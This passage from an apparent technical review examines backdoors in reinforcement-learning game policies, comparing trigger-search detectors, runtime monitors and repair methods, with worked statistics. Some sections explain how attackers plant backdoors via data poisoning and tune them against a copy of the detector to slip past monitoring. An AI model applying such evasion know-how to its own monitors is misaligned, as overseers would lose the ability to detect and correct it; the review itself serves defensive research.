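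3. If that sum is unusually high, the opponent receives a large bonus. Otherwise it receives an equally large penalty. For humanoids, the test is simply whether the suspect has fallen.
4. PPO updates the opponent, and the next short match begins.

The wait is needed because a triggered policy takes time to fail. When the researchers ran the failing and winning parts of a backdoored policy separately against an opponent that moved at random, their total rewards were hard to tell apart at first but clearly different after about 40 steps. In a test on humanoids, detection improved with longer waits and was best at 50 steps. The wait probably also helps separate backdoors from ordinary weaknesses, since the policy being tested has to keep failing against an opponent that has stopped doing anything.

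For ants, "unusually high" has a precise definition. Guo and colleagues ran the suspect against an idle opponent 500 times and set the threshold at

*T* = median + 4 × 1.4826 × MAD,

where MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a run from the median. The factor 1.4826 converts it to a standard deviation if the results follow a bell curve, so a sequence counts as a trigger if it does more than four standard deviations' worth of extra damage.

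This procedure can miss or misidentify standing still, the trigger that Wang and colleagues used in BACKDOORL. If an ant usually collapses when its opponent stops moving, most of the 500 reference runs will include the collapse, and the threshold will be too high for any sequence to stand out. A humanoid suspect would instead fall during the wait after almost any sequence, so the search would flag the policy but attribute the fall to the wrong actions. Guo and colleagues did not run into either problem because their triggers were random actions. A checker should start by playing the suspect against an idle opponent and comparing the results with those of a benign policy.

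### How many seeds a search needs

Whether a trigger works can depend on how the match starts. PolicyCleanse therefore trains a separate opponent on each of many fixed random seeds, which determine details of the environment such as the starting positions. The *trigger detection success rate* (TDSR) is the share of seeds on which the search finds a working trigger. PolicyCleanse classifies a policy as backdoored if the search succeeds on at least one seed.

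Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 benign policies for each game and type of body. They report that the search found a trigger on at least 11.6% of seeds for ants and 36.6% for humanoids within 2,000 training iterations, and never found one in a benign policy. They also report that three seeds were enough to detect every backdoored policy, which seems to conflict with those rates. If each seed independently had an 11.6% chance of success, three seeds would detect only 1 − 0.884³, or 31%, of the policies.

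The figures come from different tests. The 11.6% is the lowest rate in an experiment that included two weaker kinds of backdoored policy, which responded to the trigger by standing still or moving at random. The three-seed result comes from a separate test on 50 policies, in which a single seed was enough to detect about 80% in three of the four games. At 80% per seed, three seeds would detect 99.2%, which is close to the reported result.

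A checker does not know which kind of backdoor the policy has, so three seeds is too few. With an 11.6% chance of detection per seed, it takes 38 seeds to reach a 99% chance. This assumes that every policy is equally easy to trigger. If the average includes some policies on which the search almost never works, extra seeds will help little with those.

### Pseudo-triggers

A search usually finds sequences other than the attacker's, which Guo and colleagues call *pseudo-triggers*. In their tests, a pseudo-trigger could look quite different from the real trigger, but the suspect's reward fell in much the same way after either one. This is possible because the network learned only to separate the recorded triggers from normal play, and many other sequences fall on the trigger's side of that boundary.

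Chen and colleagues measured how closely the action sequences found by their search method resembled the real trigger, by adding up the differences between sequences. For the humanoid, the average distance from the real trigger was 8.9 for the sequences they found and 12.7 for normal play. For the ant, the distances were 4.5 and 5.6. Their description of this as a close match is generous, because the sequences they found were only about 30% closer to the real trigger than normal play was for the humanoid, and 20% closer for the ant.

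Finding a pseudo-trigger is enough to reject a policy, and both teams also use pseudo-triggers to repair policies, but a pseudo-trigger doesn't reveal what the attacker plans to do.

A pseudo-trigger may also be a weakness that nobody planted. Guo and colleagues argue that it must come from the backdoor because the search found nothing in their benign policies. But in Run to Goal and You Shall Not Pass, the benign policies were networks without memory, trained by reinforcement learning, while the backdoored ones were LSTMs trained to copy recordings. A network that has only copied normal matches might react badly to strange opponents even if the recordings contained no trigger. A better control would be an LSTM trained the same way on clean recordings.

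### Searching with a tree

Chen and colleagues' method, Plan2Cleanse, trains no opponent. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that builds up a tree of possible continuations from a given position. Each branch is one opponent action, and the suspect replies as its policy dictates. One round of the search works like this:

1. Start at the root, which is the position being examined, and follow existing branches to the edge of the tree.
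2. Choose a new opponent action there.
3. Play it, continue to a fixed depth, and add up the suspect's negated reward.
4. Use the result to update the scores of all the actions that led there.

When the budget runs out, the program replays the highest-scoring sequences and keeps those that reliably make the suspect fail.

Joint movements are continuous, so the program can't try every possible action in step 2. Plan2Cleanse divides the possible actions at each position into *Voronoi cells*, one for each action already tried there. Each cell contains all the actions that are closer to its tried action than to any other. With probability ω, the program picks a new action at random from the whole range. Otherwise, it picks one at random from the cell of the best action so far.

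Suppose the opponent has a single joint with settings from 0 to 1, and the program has tried 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9. The boundaries lie halfway between neighbours, so the cells run from 0 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.65, and 0.65 to 1. If 0.4 did the most damage, the next action will usually come from the middle cell. If that action is 0.5, the cell around 0.4 shrinks to 0.25 to 0.45, and the cell around 0.5 runs from 0.45 to 0.7. The program samples more and more finely around the most damaging actions, while the occasional random choice keeps it from getting stuck there.

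Step 4 uses the *max-backup rule*:

*Q*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ← *r*ₜ⁻ + γ · max *Q*(*s*ₜ₊₁, *a*ₜ₊₁),

where the maximum runs over the next actions tried so far. An action's score is therefore the immediate damage plus the discounted score of the best continuation found. Tree searches more often use the average over continuations, which works badly for triggers. Imagine an opening move with 100 continuations, of which 99 do nothing and one completes the trigger and scores 500. Its average is 5. A different opening whose continuations all score 20 would look better, and the search would drift away from the trigger. Under the max-backup rule the first opening scores about 500 and the other about 20.

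One lucky result can permanently inflate a score, so the replay at the end matters. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the reward at every step. The detection rate barely changed, and there were no false alarms in 100,000 episodes.

They also tried removing all reward except +1 for a win and −1 for a loss at the end of the match, and reported a TDSR still close to 1. This is puzzling for humanoids because the search looked only 10 steps ahead, and the fast-failing humanoids in BACKDOORL took at least 40 steps on average to lose. Nearly every sequence should therefore have scored zero. Perhaps the program also scored falls, which Chen and colleagues allow as an alternative signal. A checker whose game has rewards only at the end should not rely on this result without a deeper search or some other measure of failure.

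### Results, and the surprising strength of random play

Chen and colleagues compared Plan2Cleanse with PolicyCleanse and with an opponent that acted at random. They ran each method on 500 seeds, with up to 1,000 episodes per seed. Besides Run to Goal, they used a simulated mobile-phone network in which one malicious phone's signals make the controller disconnect other users. They tested controllers that responded to the trigger almost always, sometimes or rarely.

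The table gives the average TDSR. The number in brackets is how many seeds would be needed for a 99% chance of finding a trigger, if seeds were independent and triggers were equally easy to find in all policies.

| Policy under test | Random play | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, ant | 0.586 (6) | 0.595 (6) | 0.946 (2) |
| Run to Goal, humanoid | 0.030 (152) | 0.609 (5) | 0.997 (1) |
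| Phone network, almost always responds | 0.013 (352) | 0.949 (2) | 0.936 (2) |
| Phone network, sometimes responds | 0.020 (228) | 0.484 (7) | 0.906 (2) |
| Phone network, rarely responds | 0.015 (305) | 0.121 (36) | 0.735 (4) |

Plan2Cleanse was the most reliable method overall, and its advantage was greatest when the policy seldom responded. But TDSR measures success per seed, so a low value mainly means the search needs more seeds. With 500 seeds, even random play should find about 15 triggers in an average humanoid.

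The bracketed numbers are least reliable in the bottom row, where PolicyCleanse's TDSR has a standard deviation of 0.133, larger than its average of 0.121. If this spread reflects differences between policies, some of them may be nearly undetectable with PolicyCleanse.

On ants, PolicyCleanse did no better than random play. Its lead of 0.009 was far smaller than the standard deviations of 0.175 and 0.235. Chen and colleagues point out that the original PolicyCleanse tests did not include random search, so nobody knew how much the training contributed. They also note that PolicyCleanse did better on humanoids with a larger budget, reaching about 80% after 3,000 episodes.

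Random play's 0.586 for ants corresponds to only about one success in 1,100 episodes, if all episodes are equally likely to succeed. For humanoids, the rate is about one in 33,000. This raises the question of why ants are roughly thirty times easier.

Chen and colleagues suggest that an ant's movements are more constrained than a humanoid's, so random actions have a reasonable chance of hitting the trigger. This is plausible, since a random setting of an ant's eight joints is more likely to land near a given target than a random setting of a humanoid's seventeen. The search settings may also have contributed, because the ant searches ran for 60 steps and the humanoid searches for only 10. To count as failing, an ant only had to lose an unusual amount of reward, while a humanoid had to fall over.

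Another possibility is that the ants reacted to unfamiliar behaviour in general. Some of Chen and colleagues' triggers were random action sequences, and a network can learn to recognise these by treating any erratic behaviour as the trigger. Guo and colleagues suspected something similar in their Sumo humanoids. This can't be the full explanation, because Chen and colleagues chose the humanoids' triggers in the same way. It's also unlikely that random play beats any ant, backdoored or not, because Plan2Cleanse tries many random actions during its search and found no triggers in a benign policy.

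Random play needs no tuning, so a checker may as well run it first, against both the suspect policy and a benign one. Anyone who proposes a new search method should report random play as a baseline.

### Choosing the settings

The two teams made these choices:

| Setting | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the sequences tried | 40 steps (ants), 10 (humanoids) | 60 steps (ants), 10 (humanoids) |
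| Failure for ants | Loss above the threshold *T*, based on 500 runs against an idle opponent | The same rule, based on 500 random sequences |
| Failure for humanoids | A fall | A fall |
| Budget per seed | Up to 2,500 training iterations | Up to 1,000 episodes |
| Backdoored policies tested | 50 per game and body | 10 per environment |

Guo and colleagues' search took about six hours to run 2,500 iterations on one graphics card, though it usually found a pseudo-trigger within 1,000 iterations, or about two and a half hours. If those times are for a single seed, running all 2,500 iterations for 38 seeds, one after another, would take more than nine days.

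Chen and colleagues report that Plan2Cleanse used an average of 46 simulated steps per trigger for humanoids and 384 for ants, compared with 765 and 1,296 for PolicyCleanse. The 46-step figure is probably the total number of steps divided by the number of triggers found, because a search that has found one trigger can find many similar ones nearby. Finding the first trigger should take more than 46 steps, which is fewer than five sequences of 10 steps, because the search has to begin with random guesses, and these almost never work on humanoids.

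A search that always begins at the start of the match can miss a backdoor that only works later. Wang and colleagues' Sumo trigger came about 60 steps in. Chen and colleagues note that any position can serve as the root of the tree, so a checker can save positions from several stages of normal matches, along with the suspect's memory, and search from each. Tree search already needs a simulator that can restore earlier positions or replay the same actions exactly, because it keeps returning to those positions.

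The choice of position also affects how visible a failure is. In the phone network, backdoors were harder to detect when users were close to a base station, because their strong normal signal masked the damage. For distant users, Plan2Cleanse's TDSR was 0.72 and PolicyCleanse's was 0.40.

The humanoid searches used sequences of only 10 steps, although the triggers in Guo and colleagues' default set-up lasted 25. The searches worked because the networks reacted to parts of the trigger or to something like it. Chen and colleagues found that detection was stable over a wide range of search depths. Both results depend on backdoors that respond to partial or approximate triggers. A 10-step search could never activate a backdoor that responded only to a complete 25-step sequence.

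The checker should define failure by the harm that matters, such as a fall, a collision or a lost connection, and measure how often a benign policy fails in that way. A search tries thousands of sequences, so it will eventually find even rare accidents. If scores follow a bell curve, the probability of one at least four standard deviations above the average is about 1 in 32,000, so a search with 1,000 episodes on each of 500 seeds would produce about 16 by chance. Before accepting a candidate, the checker should replay it many times, including on seeds the search did not use.

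### Responses that cost the policy nothing

Both methods look for falling reward, so they can miss a backdoor whose response barely lowers it. The backdoors in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2025) can be of this kind. The attacker wants the policy to take one fixed action whenever the trigger appears, and the attack succeeds if the policy does so, whether or not the action does any harm.

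After each episode, the attacker edits the learner's stored experience, adding the trigger to the recorded observation in a small share of steps. If the learner's action at one of those steps turned out well, the attacker also replaces the recorded action with the target action. The learner then trains on data in which the target action leads to good results whenever the trigger is present.

Earlier attacks gave the learner a false reward for the target action, but this fails when the training program limits the size of rewards. Rathbun and colleagues give a simple example. One action leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, worth γ/(1 − γ) in total, while the target action ends the episode with no reward. When γ is 0.99, the first action is worth 99. If rewards can't exceed 1, a false reward raises the value of the target action only to 1, so the learner doesn't choose it. After the relabelling,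 the target action appears to lead to the same future rewards as the first action and also earns the false reward, for a total of 100.

Uddin and colleagues also tested this attack, Q-Incept. It made the policy take the target action 100% of the time in five of seven environments, with the trigger in at most 0.3% of training steps. In most environments, the policies otherwise played about as well as before.

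Rathbun and colleagues call their attack "reward constrained", but the constraint applies to the false rewards used in training and does not limit how much reward the agent loses when it responds to the trigger. That loss depends on the game. In Breakout, the target action was to do nothing, which a player can often do for several steps without penalty, so a search guided by reward would find no change. In a motorway simulation, the target action was to merge right, which often caused a crash, and a search could detect the resulting loss of reward.

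These were single-player environments with triggers written into the observation, but a response triggered by an opponent's behaviour can also do little harm. In Pong, the backdoor that Liu and colleagues planted makes the agent move down four times, which loses it at most a point, and often nothing if the ball is far away. The damage from repeated triggers adds up over a match, but one trigger followed by a 50-step wait might not visibly reduce the agent's performance.

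Chen and colleagues suggest that a checker can add penalties for unwanted behaviour, such as instability or a safety violation. This helps if the checker can guess how the policy will respond to the trigger. Otherwise, the checker has to search for any change in the policy's actions, whether or not it lowers the reward.

An attacker can also make the failure too gradual to detect. Guo and colleagues built their slower-failing policies by setting a target for how badly the failing half should play, planting the backdoor, and running PolicyCleanse on the result. If the search found a trigger, they made the failure milder. If it didn't, they made the failure more severe. This usually took 10 to 13 rounds per game. The attacker needs only a copy of the detector, although the resulting backdoor is weaker.

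### Triggers that allow no near misses

A search guided by reward also needs sequences somewhat like the trigger to do some damage, so that it can improve on them. If only the exact sequence works, all other sequences score the same and the reward gives the search no direction.

Guo and Huang tested PolicyCleanse on backdoors of this stricter kind. They used a hard-coded switch like the one Wang and colleagues built to produce training data, but left it in the finished policy. They then measured how well PolicyCleanse could tell triggered time steps from normal ones:

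| Game | AUROC, learned backdoor | AUROC, hard-coded backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 0.617 | 0.502 |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 0.759 | 0.502 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 0.786 | 0.506 |
| Sumo (humanoids) | 0.708 | 0.503 |

The hard-coded results are at chance level. Guo was also the lead author of PolicyCleanse, so a rival's poor setup is unlikely to be the reason. But the scores are for individual time steps, a task PolicyCleanse was not designed for, and they don't measure what share of hard-coded policies it would flag before use.

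Guo and Huang say that methods based on optimisation are ineffective against a hard-coded backdoor because it bypasses the learned parameters. This can't be quite right for PolicyCleanse, which only plays against the suspect and never uses its parameters. A hard-coded backdoor can make the suspect lose just as visibly as a learned one can. The more likely reason is that far fewer sequences trigger a hard-coded rule than trigger a trained network.

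Suppose a rule requires each of an ant's eight joint actions to fall within a window covering a tenth of its range. A random action would satisfy it about once in 100 million attempts, and a random pair of actions would satisfy a two-step trigger about once in 10¹⁶. If nothing happens until the whole sequence is complete, a tree search does no better than random play, because all the branches look equally bad. A hard-coded rule with a broad condition, such as "the opponent has barely moved for four steps", would be much easier to find.

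Reading the program would expose a hard-coded switch, but an attacker might be able to train a learned backdoor to ignore behaviour that only resembles the trigger, by adding near misses to the recordings and pairing them with normal play. Neither search paper tested such a policy, and it is unclear how strict an LSTM's backdoor could become before it stopped working reliably.

Both search teams built their opponent-triggered policies with the BACKDOORL method. The triggers were random actions or, in some of Chen and colleagues' policies, deliberate movements such as bending a limb. High detection rates on these policies are good evidence that search works against tolerant backdoors with a dramatic response, but much weaker evidence that it works against Liu and colleagues' policies, whose response is brief and mild.

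A checker could search those policies for a trigger by trying every short sequence of actions, because Atari games have few possible actions. Pong has three effective moves and therefore only 81 four-step sequences. The checker could try each one 100 times, for 8,100 trials in all, and compare what the suspect policy does next with what it does in normal play. This test would not depend on the reward. However, the number of sequences triples with every extra step and reaches 59,049 for a trigger ten steps long.

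## Watching the policy's own behaviour during play

A search can miss a backdoor, and triggers that honest opponents also produce are hard to filter out. A developer who runs the policy anyway can monitor the policy's own actions instead. For example, a humanoid that falls over when its opponent stands still is behaving abnormally, even though the opponent may look ordinary. The developer doesn't have to guess the trigger's form or length, and should have time to act on an alarm. Guo and Huang found that triggered policies typically failed only after at least seven bad steps in a row in Atari games, and at least ten in the robot games.

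### Scoring the policy's actions

*BehaviorGuard* compares the policy's action probabilities with their usual values. In an Atari game, the policy gives each of *K* possible actions a probability at every step. If *p*ₖ is the current probability of action *k*, and μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of that probability in clean play, the *drift score* is

*D* = ½ Σₖ ((*p*ₖ − μₖ) / (σₖ + ε))²,

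where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose a game has three actions, with average probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and standard deviations of 0.15, 0.1 and 0.1. A step with exactly average probabilities scores 0. If the policy suddenly gives the third action a probability of 0.9 and the others 0.05 each, the step scores about 32.

The detector combines two measures over a whole stretch of play: the average drift score and the *tail statistic*, which is the share of steps with a rare drift score. The method smooths the clean scores into a curve that shows how common each value is, and counts a score as rare if the curve's height at that score is below the 5th percentile of the curve's heights. It then expresses both measures in standard deviations from their clean averages, adds them and divides by √2. The detector raises an alarm if the result exceeds the 95th percentile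 for clean play, so about 5% of clean stretches raise an alarm by design. A simpler rule for single steps flags any drift score above the 95th percentile, and five flagged steps in a row activate the method's action replacement.

The averages in this formula don't account for the game situation. For example, a Pong policy might move up with probability 0.9 when the ball is above the paddle and down with probability 0.9 when it is below, with the ball in each position half the time. The probability of each action then has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so every step scores 1. The score would still be 1 if the policy moved down while the ball was above the paddle. The drift score therefore detects unusual actions, but not ordinary actions at the wrong moment.

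The drift score also depends on which policy's games are used to compute the means and standard deviations. *BehaviorGuard* says they come from "clean executions" but doesn't specify whether the suspect policy or a separate benign one was playing. If they come from the suspect's own normal games, the average drift score over those games is about *K*/2 for every policy, because each squared term averages 1. Before the trigger appears, a backdoor could then change only the spread of the scores. If the statistics come from another policy, the drift includes the ordinary differences between any two networks. A customer who has downloaded a single policy may also not have a trustworthy benign one to compare it with.

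### Drift in competitive games

*BehaviorGuard*'s main claim is that a backdoor shifts a policy's action probabilities even when the trigger is absent, because one network has to serve two conflicting goals. In Breakout, the clean policy's drift scores were tightly clustered, while those of policies with patch-trigger backdoors were more spread out, with heavier tails. In humanoid Sumo, the clean policy's scores instead varied widely, as one would expect against a changing opponent, while the BACKDOORL policies' scores were unusually concentrated.

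The researchers attribute this to BACKDOORL forcing the policy into a fixed strategy. The training method could also be responsible, because copying recorded matches tends to average out variation in the actions. A network trained to copy only clean matches would again be a useful control.

The reversal is a problem because the detector raises an alarm only when drift is high or rare scores are common. For competitive games, the researchers therefore added the *density change rate*. At each step, the method looks up how common the current drift score is, then averages how much that value changes from one step to the next. A policy that abruptly changes its behaviour should raise this average even if none of its scores is extreme. The final score is a weighted sum of all three measures, but the paper does not give the weights.

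The researchers tested the addition on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered episodes of each game. The percentages show how many triggered episodes each version detected when 1% of clean ones raised a false alarm:

| Game | Drift and tail only | Density change only | All three | AUROC, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 52% | 78% | 92% | 0.98 |
| Sumo (humanoids) | 45% | 72% | 88% | 0.96 |
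| Run to Goal (ants) | 50% | 75% | 90% | 0.97 |

The new term makes a large difference at a false-alarm rate low enough to be useful. Even without it, the AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.84, so the original detector evidently still worked despite the concentrated scores. Perhaps the scores were concentrated around a high value. All the triggered episodes came from fast-failing BACKDOORL policies.

### Continuous actions

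A drift score based on a list of action probabilities does not fit the robot games, where a policy chooses each joint's setting from a continuous range. *BehaviorGuard* reports results for these games, but the algorithm in its supplement takes action probabilities as input, and its conclusion leaves continuous-action policies to future work. Anyone rebuilding the detector for these games has to work out how to compute the drift score for continuous actions.

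Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, offer one solution. They studied cooperative teams in which an attacker takes control of one member's actions. Each teammate runs a network that predicts the member's next action as a multivariate bell curve with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. If the member then takes action *a*, its normality score is

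*z* = −½ (*a* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*a* − μ).

If the predictions are accurate, *z* has an average of −*d*/2 and a variance of *d*/2, where *d* is the number of values in an action. For an ant's eight joints, this gives an average of −4 and a standard deviation of 2. The average stays the same even though the predicted action changes at every step, so a detector can look for a lasting shift in it. Kazari and colleagues keep two running totals like DEXTER+C's, one for each direction:

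*c*⁺ ← max(0, *c*⁺ + (*z* − *m*)/*s* − *w*)

*c*⁻ ← max(0, *c*⁻ + (*m* − *z*)/*s* − *w*)

Here *m* and *s* are the expected average and standard deviation, and *w* is a small allowance for normal variation. Suppose *w* is 0.5 and an ant starts to behave strangely, scoring −10 at every step. That is three standard deviations below average, so *c*⁻ grows by 2.5 per step. If the ant does exactly what the network predicts at every step, it scores 0, and *c*⁺ grows by 1.5 per step. A two-sided test can therefore detect a policy that has become too predictable, which might make it useful for detecting the concentrated behaviour in Sumo.

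The joints need to be modelled together. In a game of tag, the full method detected random actions with an AUROC of 0.84, but a version that treated each part of the action as independent scored only 0.53. A drift score calculated separately for each joint could be similarly weak.

Kazari and colleagues also found that attacks close to normal behaviour were harder to detect but did less damage. In Pistonball, a cooperative game in which pistons push a ball, an attack that only nudged the member's actions reduced the team's reward from 228.6 to 215.1 and was detected with an AUROC of 0.581. An unrestricted attack reduced the reward to 83.1 and was detected with an AUROC of 0.999. The trade-off was less favourable to the defender in Multiwalker, where robots carry a load together. There, the nudging attack did almost a third of the damage of the unrestricted one and was detected with an AUROC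 of just 0.674.

### How PolicyGuard measures unfamiliarity

Guo and Huang take the situation into account by scoring the policy's observation and action together. Their method, PolicyGuard, needs neither the network's weights nor its action probabilities. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that makes a prediction at any point from data at similar points and also calculates how uncertain the prediction is. This uncertainty is called the *posterior variance*. In the simplest case, with one noise-free data point and a starting variance of 1, the variance at distance *r* from that point is

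1 − exp(−*r*²/ℓ²),

where ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades. The variance is about 0.01 at a distance of 0.1ℓ, 0.63 at ℓ and 0.98 at 2ℓ.

PolicyGuard first records 20,000 episodes of the suspect policy playing normally. A recurrent network condenses each step, together with everything before it, into a list of numbers. A Gaussian process then learns to predict the match's final reward from these lists. During later play, the method uses only the variance of this prediction. A high variance means the policy's behaviour in its current situation is unlike anything in the recordings.

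The model also uses a summary of the complete match, which isn't available during play, so Guo and Huang use *pseudo-trajectories* in place of the complete match. At step 20 of a 60-step match, for example, the program takes the real first 20 steps and adds the last 40 steps of a recorded normal match. It repeats this with many recordings, calculates the variance at step 20 for each combination, and averages the middle half of the results. In the tests, the method worked best with at least 64 pseudo-trajectories. The recorded steps affect only the match summary, because the recurrent network processes steps in order and its description of step 20 cannot depend on later ones.

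### Detecting the response, not the trigger

Guo and Huang include a theorem that limits the variance at any step. With the similarity between identical steps set to 1, it reads

variance ≤ (*n*(4*L*ρ − *L*²ρ²) + σ²) / (*n*(1 + 2*L*ρ) + σ²),

where *n* is the number of recorded steps within distance ρ, *L* limits how quickly similarity changes with distance, and σ² is the noise in the data. If *L*ρ is 0.01 and σ² is 0.1, the limit is 1 when there are no recorded steps nearby, 0.125 when there is one, and 0.048 when there are ten. As the recordings grow, the variance at any step typical of normal play shrinks towards zero.

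PolicyGuard can detect a policy's abnormal response to a trigger, but not the trigger alone if it is something honest opponents also do. Suppose honest opponents sometimes pause and the policy normally plays on. When an attacker pauses, the observation resembles many recorded ones, and the variance stays low as long as the policy keeps playing normally. The variance rises only when the policy does something unusual for that situation.

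Accidental triggers can contaminate the recordings, as they can contaminate the clean sample used for sanitisation. If they occurred in 3% of matches, about 600 of the 20,000 recorded episodes would contain the backdoor response, and the Gaussian process would treat it as normal behaviour. A developer should check the recorded losses for a recurring pattern before fitting the model.

Ordinary failures cause a similar difficulty. Wang and colleagues' humanoid would lose about half of its recorded games in You Shall Not Pass even without the trigger. A fall with no opponent nearby might still stand out, but a triggered stumble that resembled the policy's usual ones would be much harder to detect.

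According to another theorem in the paper, triggered steps have higher expected scores than normal ones. The theorem assumes that triggered steps lie farther from the model's reference points than normal steps, which is close to assuming that the detector works. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee detection of a response designed to resemble normal play.

### PolicyGuard's results

Guo and Huang tested PolicyGuard on BACKDOORL policies and on versions with a hard-coded switch. They compared it with SHINE, an earlier defence that needs the complete match before it can judge any step.

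| Game | PolicyGuard, learned backdoor | SHINE, learned backdoor | PolicyGuard, hard-coded backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 0.766 | 0.781 | 0.827 |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 0.895 | 0.789 | 0.904 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 0.896 | 0.802 | 0.901 |
| Sumo (humanoids) | 0.881 | 0.816 | 0.881 |
| Average AUROC | 0.859 | 0.796 | 0.878 |

PolicyGuard did at least as well on hard-coded backdoors as on learned ones. This makes sense because it monitors the response, and a hard-coded backdoor runs the failing policy itself rather than an imperfect copy. These scores are for single steps, so they can't be compared with the AUROCs for *BehaviorGuard*, which appear to be for whole episodes.

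The result for ants is the weakest and the hardest to interpret, because Guo and Huang report a higher AUROC in a separate test than in either of their main results for that game. In that test, which used trigger lengths from 5 to 20 steps, the AUROC for ants stayed above 0.85.

In PolicyGuard's tests, the opponent's trigger actions were sampled at random. An opponent that moves randomly looks strange, and PolicyGuard's input includes the observation of that opponent, so some of the high variance may have come from the trigger itself rather than the policy's response to it. A tester could check this by performing the same trigger against a benign policy and measuring how much the variance rises. The results also do not show how well the method would work if the opponent's trigger were to stand still.

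The choice of test steps raises two more doubts. The researchers took triggered steps only from the first four after activation, which is a fair test of early warning. But the opponent had a 20% chance of starting the trigger at each step, so 89% of triggers would begin within the first ten steps of a match. Unless the normal steps came from equally early in the match, the detector may partly have recognised the opening, as a filter can. The test data also came from both benign and backdoored policies, all of which the researchers say they held out when fitting the Gaussian process. This conflicts with the method they describe, which fits the model to the suspect policy's own games. It also means the scores could partly reflect differences between networks. A cleaner test would compare triggered and untriggered steps from the same policy at the same stage of the match.

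### Attackers who know about the detector

Guo and Huang also tried to build backdoors that PolicyGuard would miss. In Run to Goal with humanoids and You Shall Not Pass, they added noise to the policy's normal actions, adjusting it until the variance matched the normal level of about 0.035. They then trained a policy to produce these noisy actions after a random trigger. The backdoor began to work only when more than 40% of the training data was poisoned, but the policy then played much worse without the trigger, and the variance after the trigger rose well above normal.

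One likely reason for the failure is that the noisy actions were too close to normal ones for the network to learn much from them. This is encouraging, but it covers only one way of disguising the response. An attacker could instead copy how an honest but weaker player loses. The same researchers adapted a patch trigger in Breakout to lower the variance, and the detector still had an AUROC of 0.837 after they refitted it. *BehaviorGuard* leaves attackers who deliberately minimise drift to future work.

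Neither detector's published tests include the policies that Liu and colleagues trained through a malicious partner. When triggered, these policies move down or idle, and both actions are common in normal play. PolicyGuard might detect the response because it considers the action together with the situation, but the response lasts only four steps.

Evidence from robot arms suggests that purposeful responses are hard to detect. *TMT* (2026) compares detectors for robots that follow written instructions using camera images. One anomaly detector, ReDiffuser, caught 100% of triggered runs when the backdoor disrupted the robot's task, but only 15% when the backdoor made the robot pursue the attacker's goal through normal-looking movements. In both tests, the detector was trained on only three of the ten tasks. When trained on normal runs from all ten, it caught 69% of the purposeful attacks.

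Some of this gap may come from the triggers. The disruptive attack used a white patch in the camera image, and ReDiffuser raised the alarm as soon as the patch appeared, before the robot did anything wrong. So it was probably detecting the patch's effect on its input, not the disrupted behaviour. It could not rely on such a signal if the trigger were an opponent's ordinary behaviour.

### False alarms over a whole game

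Monitoring the policy does not avoid the false-alarm problem that filters have. If each normal step has a probability *q* of raising a false alarm, and steps are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a game of *n* steps is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

The table uses 60 steps, a typical length for Wang and colleagues' matches. Its last column estimates how many triggered steps a detector with PolicyGuard's average AUROC of 0.859 would catch, assuming that the scores of normal and triggered steps follow bell curves of equal width.

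| False alarms per normal step | Clean 60-step games with a false alarm | Triggered steps detected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 59% |
| 5% | 95% | 45% |
| 1% | 45% | 21% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 6% |

Even a false-alarm rate of 1% per step would disrupt almost half of clean games. A threshold strict enough to leave 94% of clean games undisrupted would miss most triggered steps. If steps were independent, it would have only about a 21% chance of detecting a triggered policy within its first four steps.

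The bell curves may make the detector look worse than it is. Guo and Huang report false-alarm rates only for Q-Incept backdoors in Pong and Breakout, where PolicyGuard detected 75% and 80% of triggered steps and raised false alarms on about 10% of normal ones. These results are better than the table's predictions, but a 10% false-alarm rate is still far too high for a detector that stops the game at the first alarm.

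In real games, steps are not independent. A policy in an unusual position tends to stay there, so false alarms come in bursts and affect fewer games. If the same 1% of steps came in bursts of five, about 11% of clean games would contain an alarm instead of 45%. But bursts also make a rule that requires several alarms in a row, which *BehaviorGuard* uses before it replaces an action, less effective at preventing false positives. With independent alarms on 5% of steps, five in a row would occur in about one clean 60-step game in 60,000. At the same 5% rate, if each flagged step had an 80% chance of being followed by another, five in a row would occur in about 22% of clean games.

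The developer can avoid these assumptions by calibrating on whole games. *TMT* records the highest score in each clean run and sets one of its thresholds slightly above the 99th percentile of those maximums. This accounts for bursts and directly controls how many runs the detector interrupts. The calibration works only if the clean runs resemble later use. In the tests with purposeful attacks, the detector raised an alarm on 0.6% of clean runs when it had examples of every task, and on 8.6% when the tasks were unfamiliar.

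In a competitive game, a new opponent could have the same effect as an unfamiliar task, and *BehaviorGuard* acknowledges that its statistics may need recalibrating when opponents change. The developer should therefore calibrate on matches against opponents of different strengths and styles, then test the threshold against honest opponents not used to set it.

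## Repairing the policy or overriding its actions

A developer who finds a backdoor in a policy can discard the policy, retrain it, or keep its weights but override its actions during play. Discarding it is safest, but a replacement may be expensive or no more trustworthy. Further training requires only normal games. Unlearning requires a working trigger, and replanning also requires a simulator that runs during play. A developer with a second, trustworthy policy can use that policy's actions instead.

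### Further training on normal games

Anyone who has the weights can keep training the policy on games without the trigger and hope that its response to the trigger fades. Wang and colleagues tried this on their own backdoored policies. They generated 1,000 normal games, trained on them for 200 passes, and tested each policy in another 1,000 games. The last column shows how much of the win rate lost to the trigger came back.

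| Game | Triggered win rate before | Triggered win rate after | Untriggered win rate before | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 23.8% | 39.0% | 49.9% | 58% |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 9.9% | 5.0% | 47.1% | None |
| You Shall Not Pass | 17.0% | 23.8% | 49.9% | 21% |
| Sumo (humanoids) | 10.9% | 22.5% | 28.1% | 67% |

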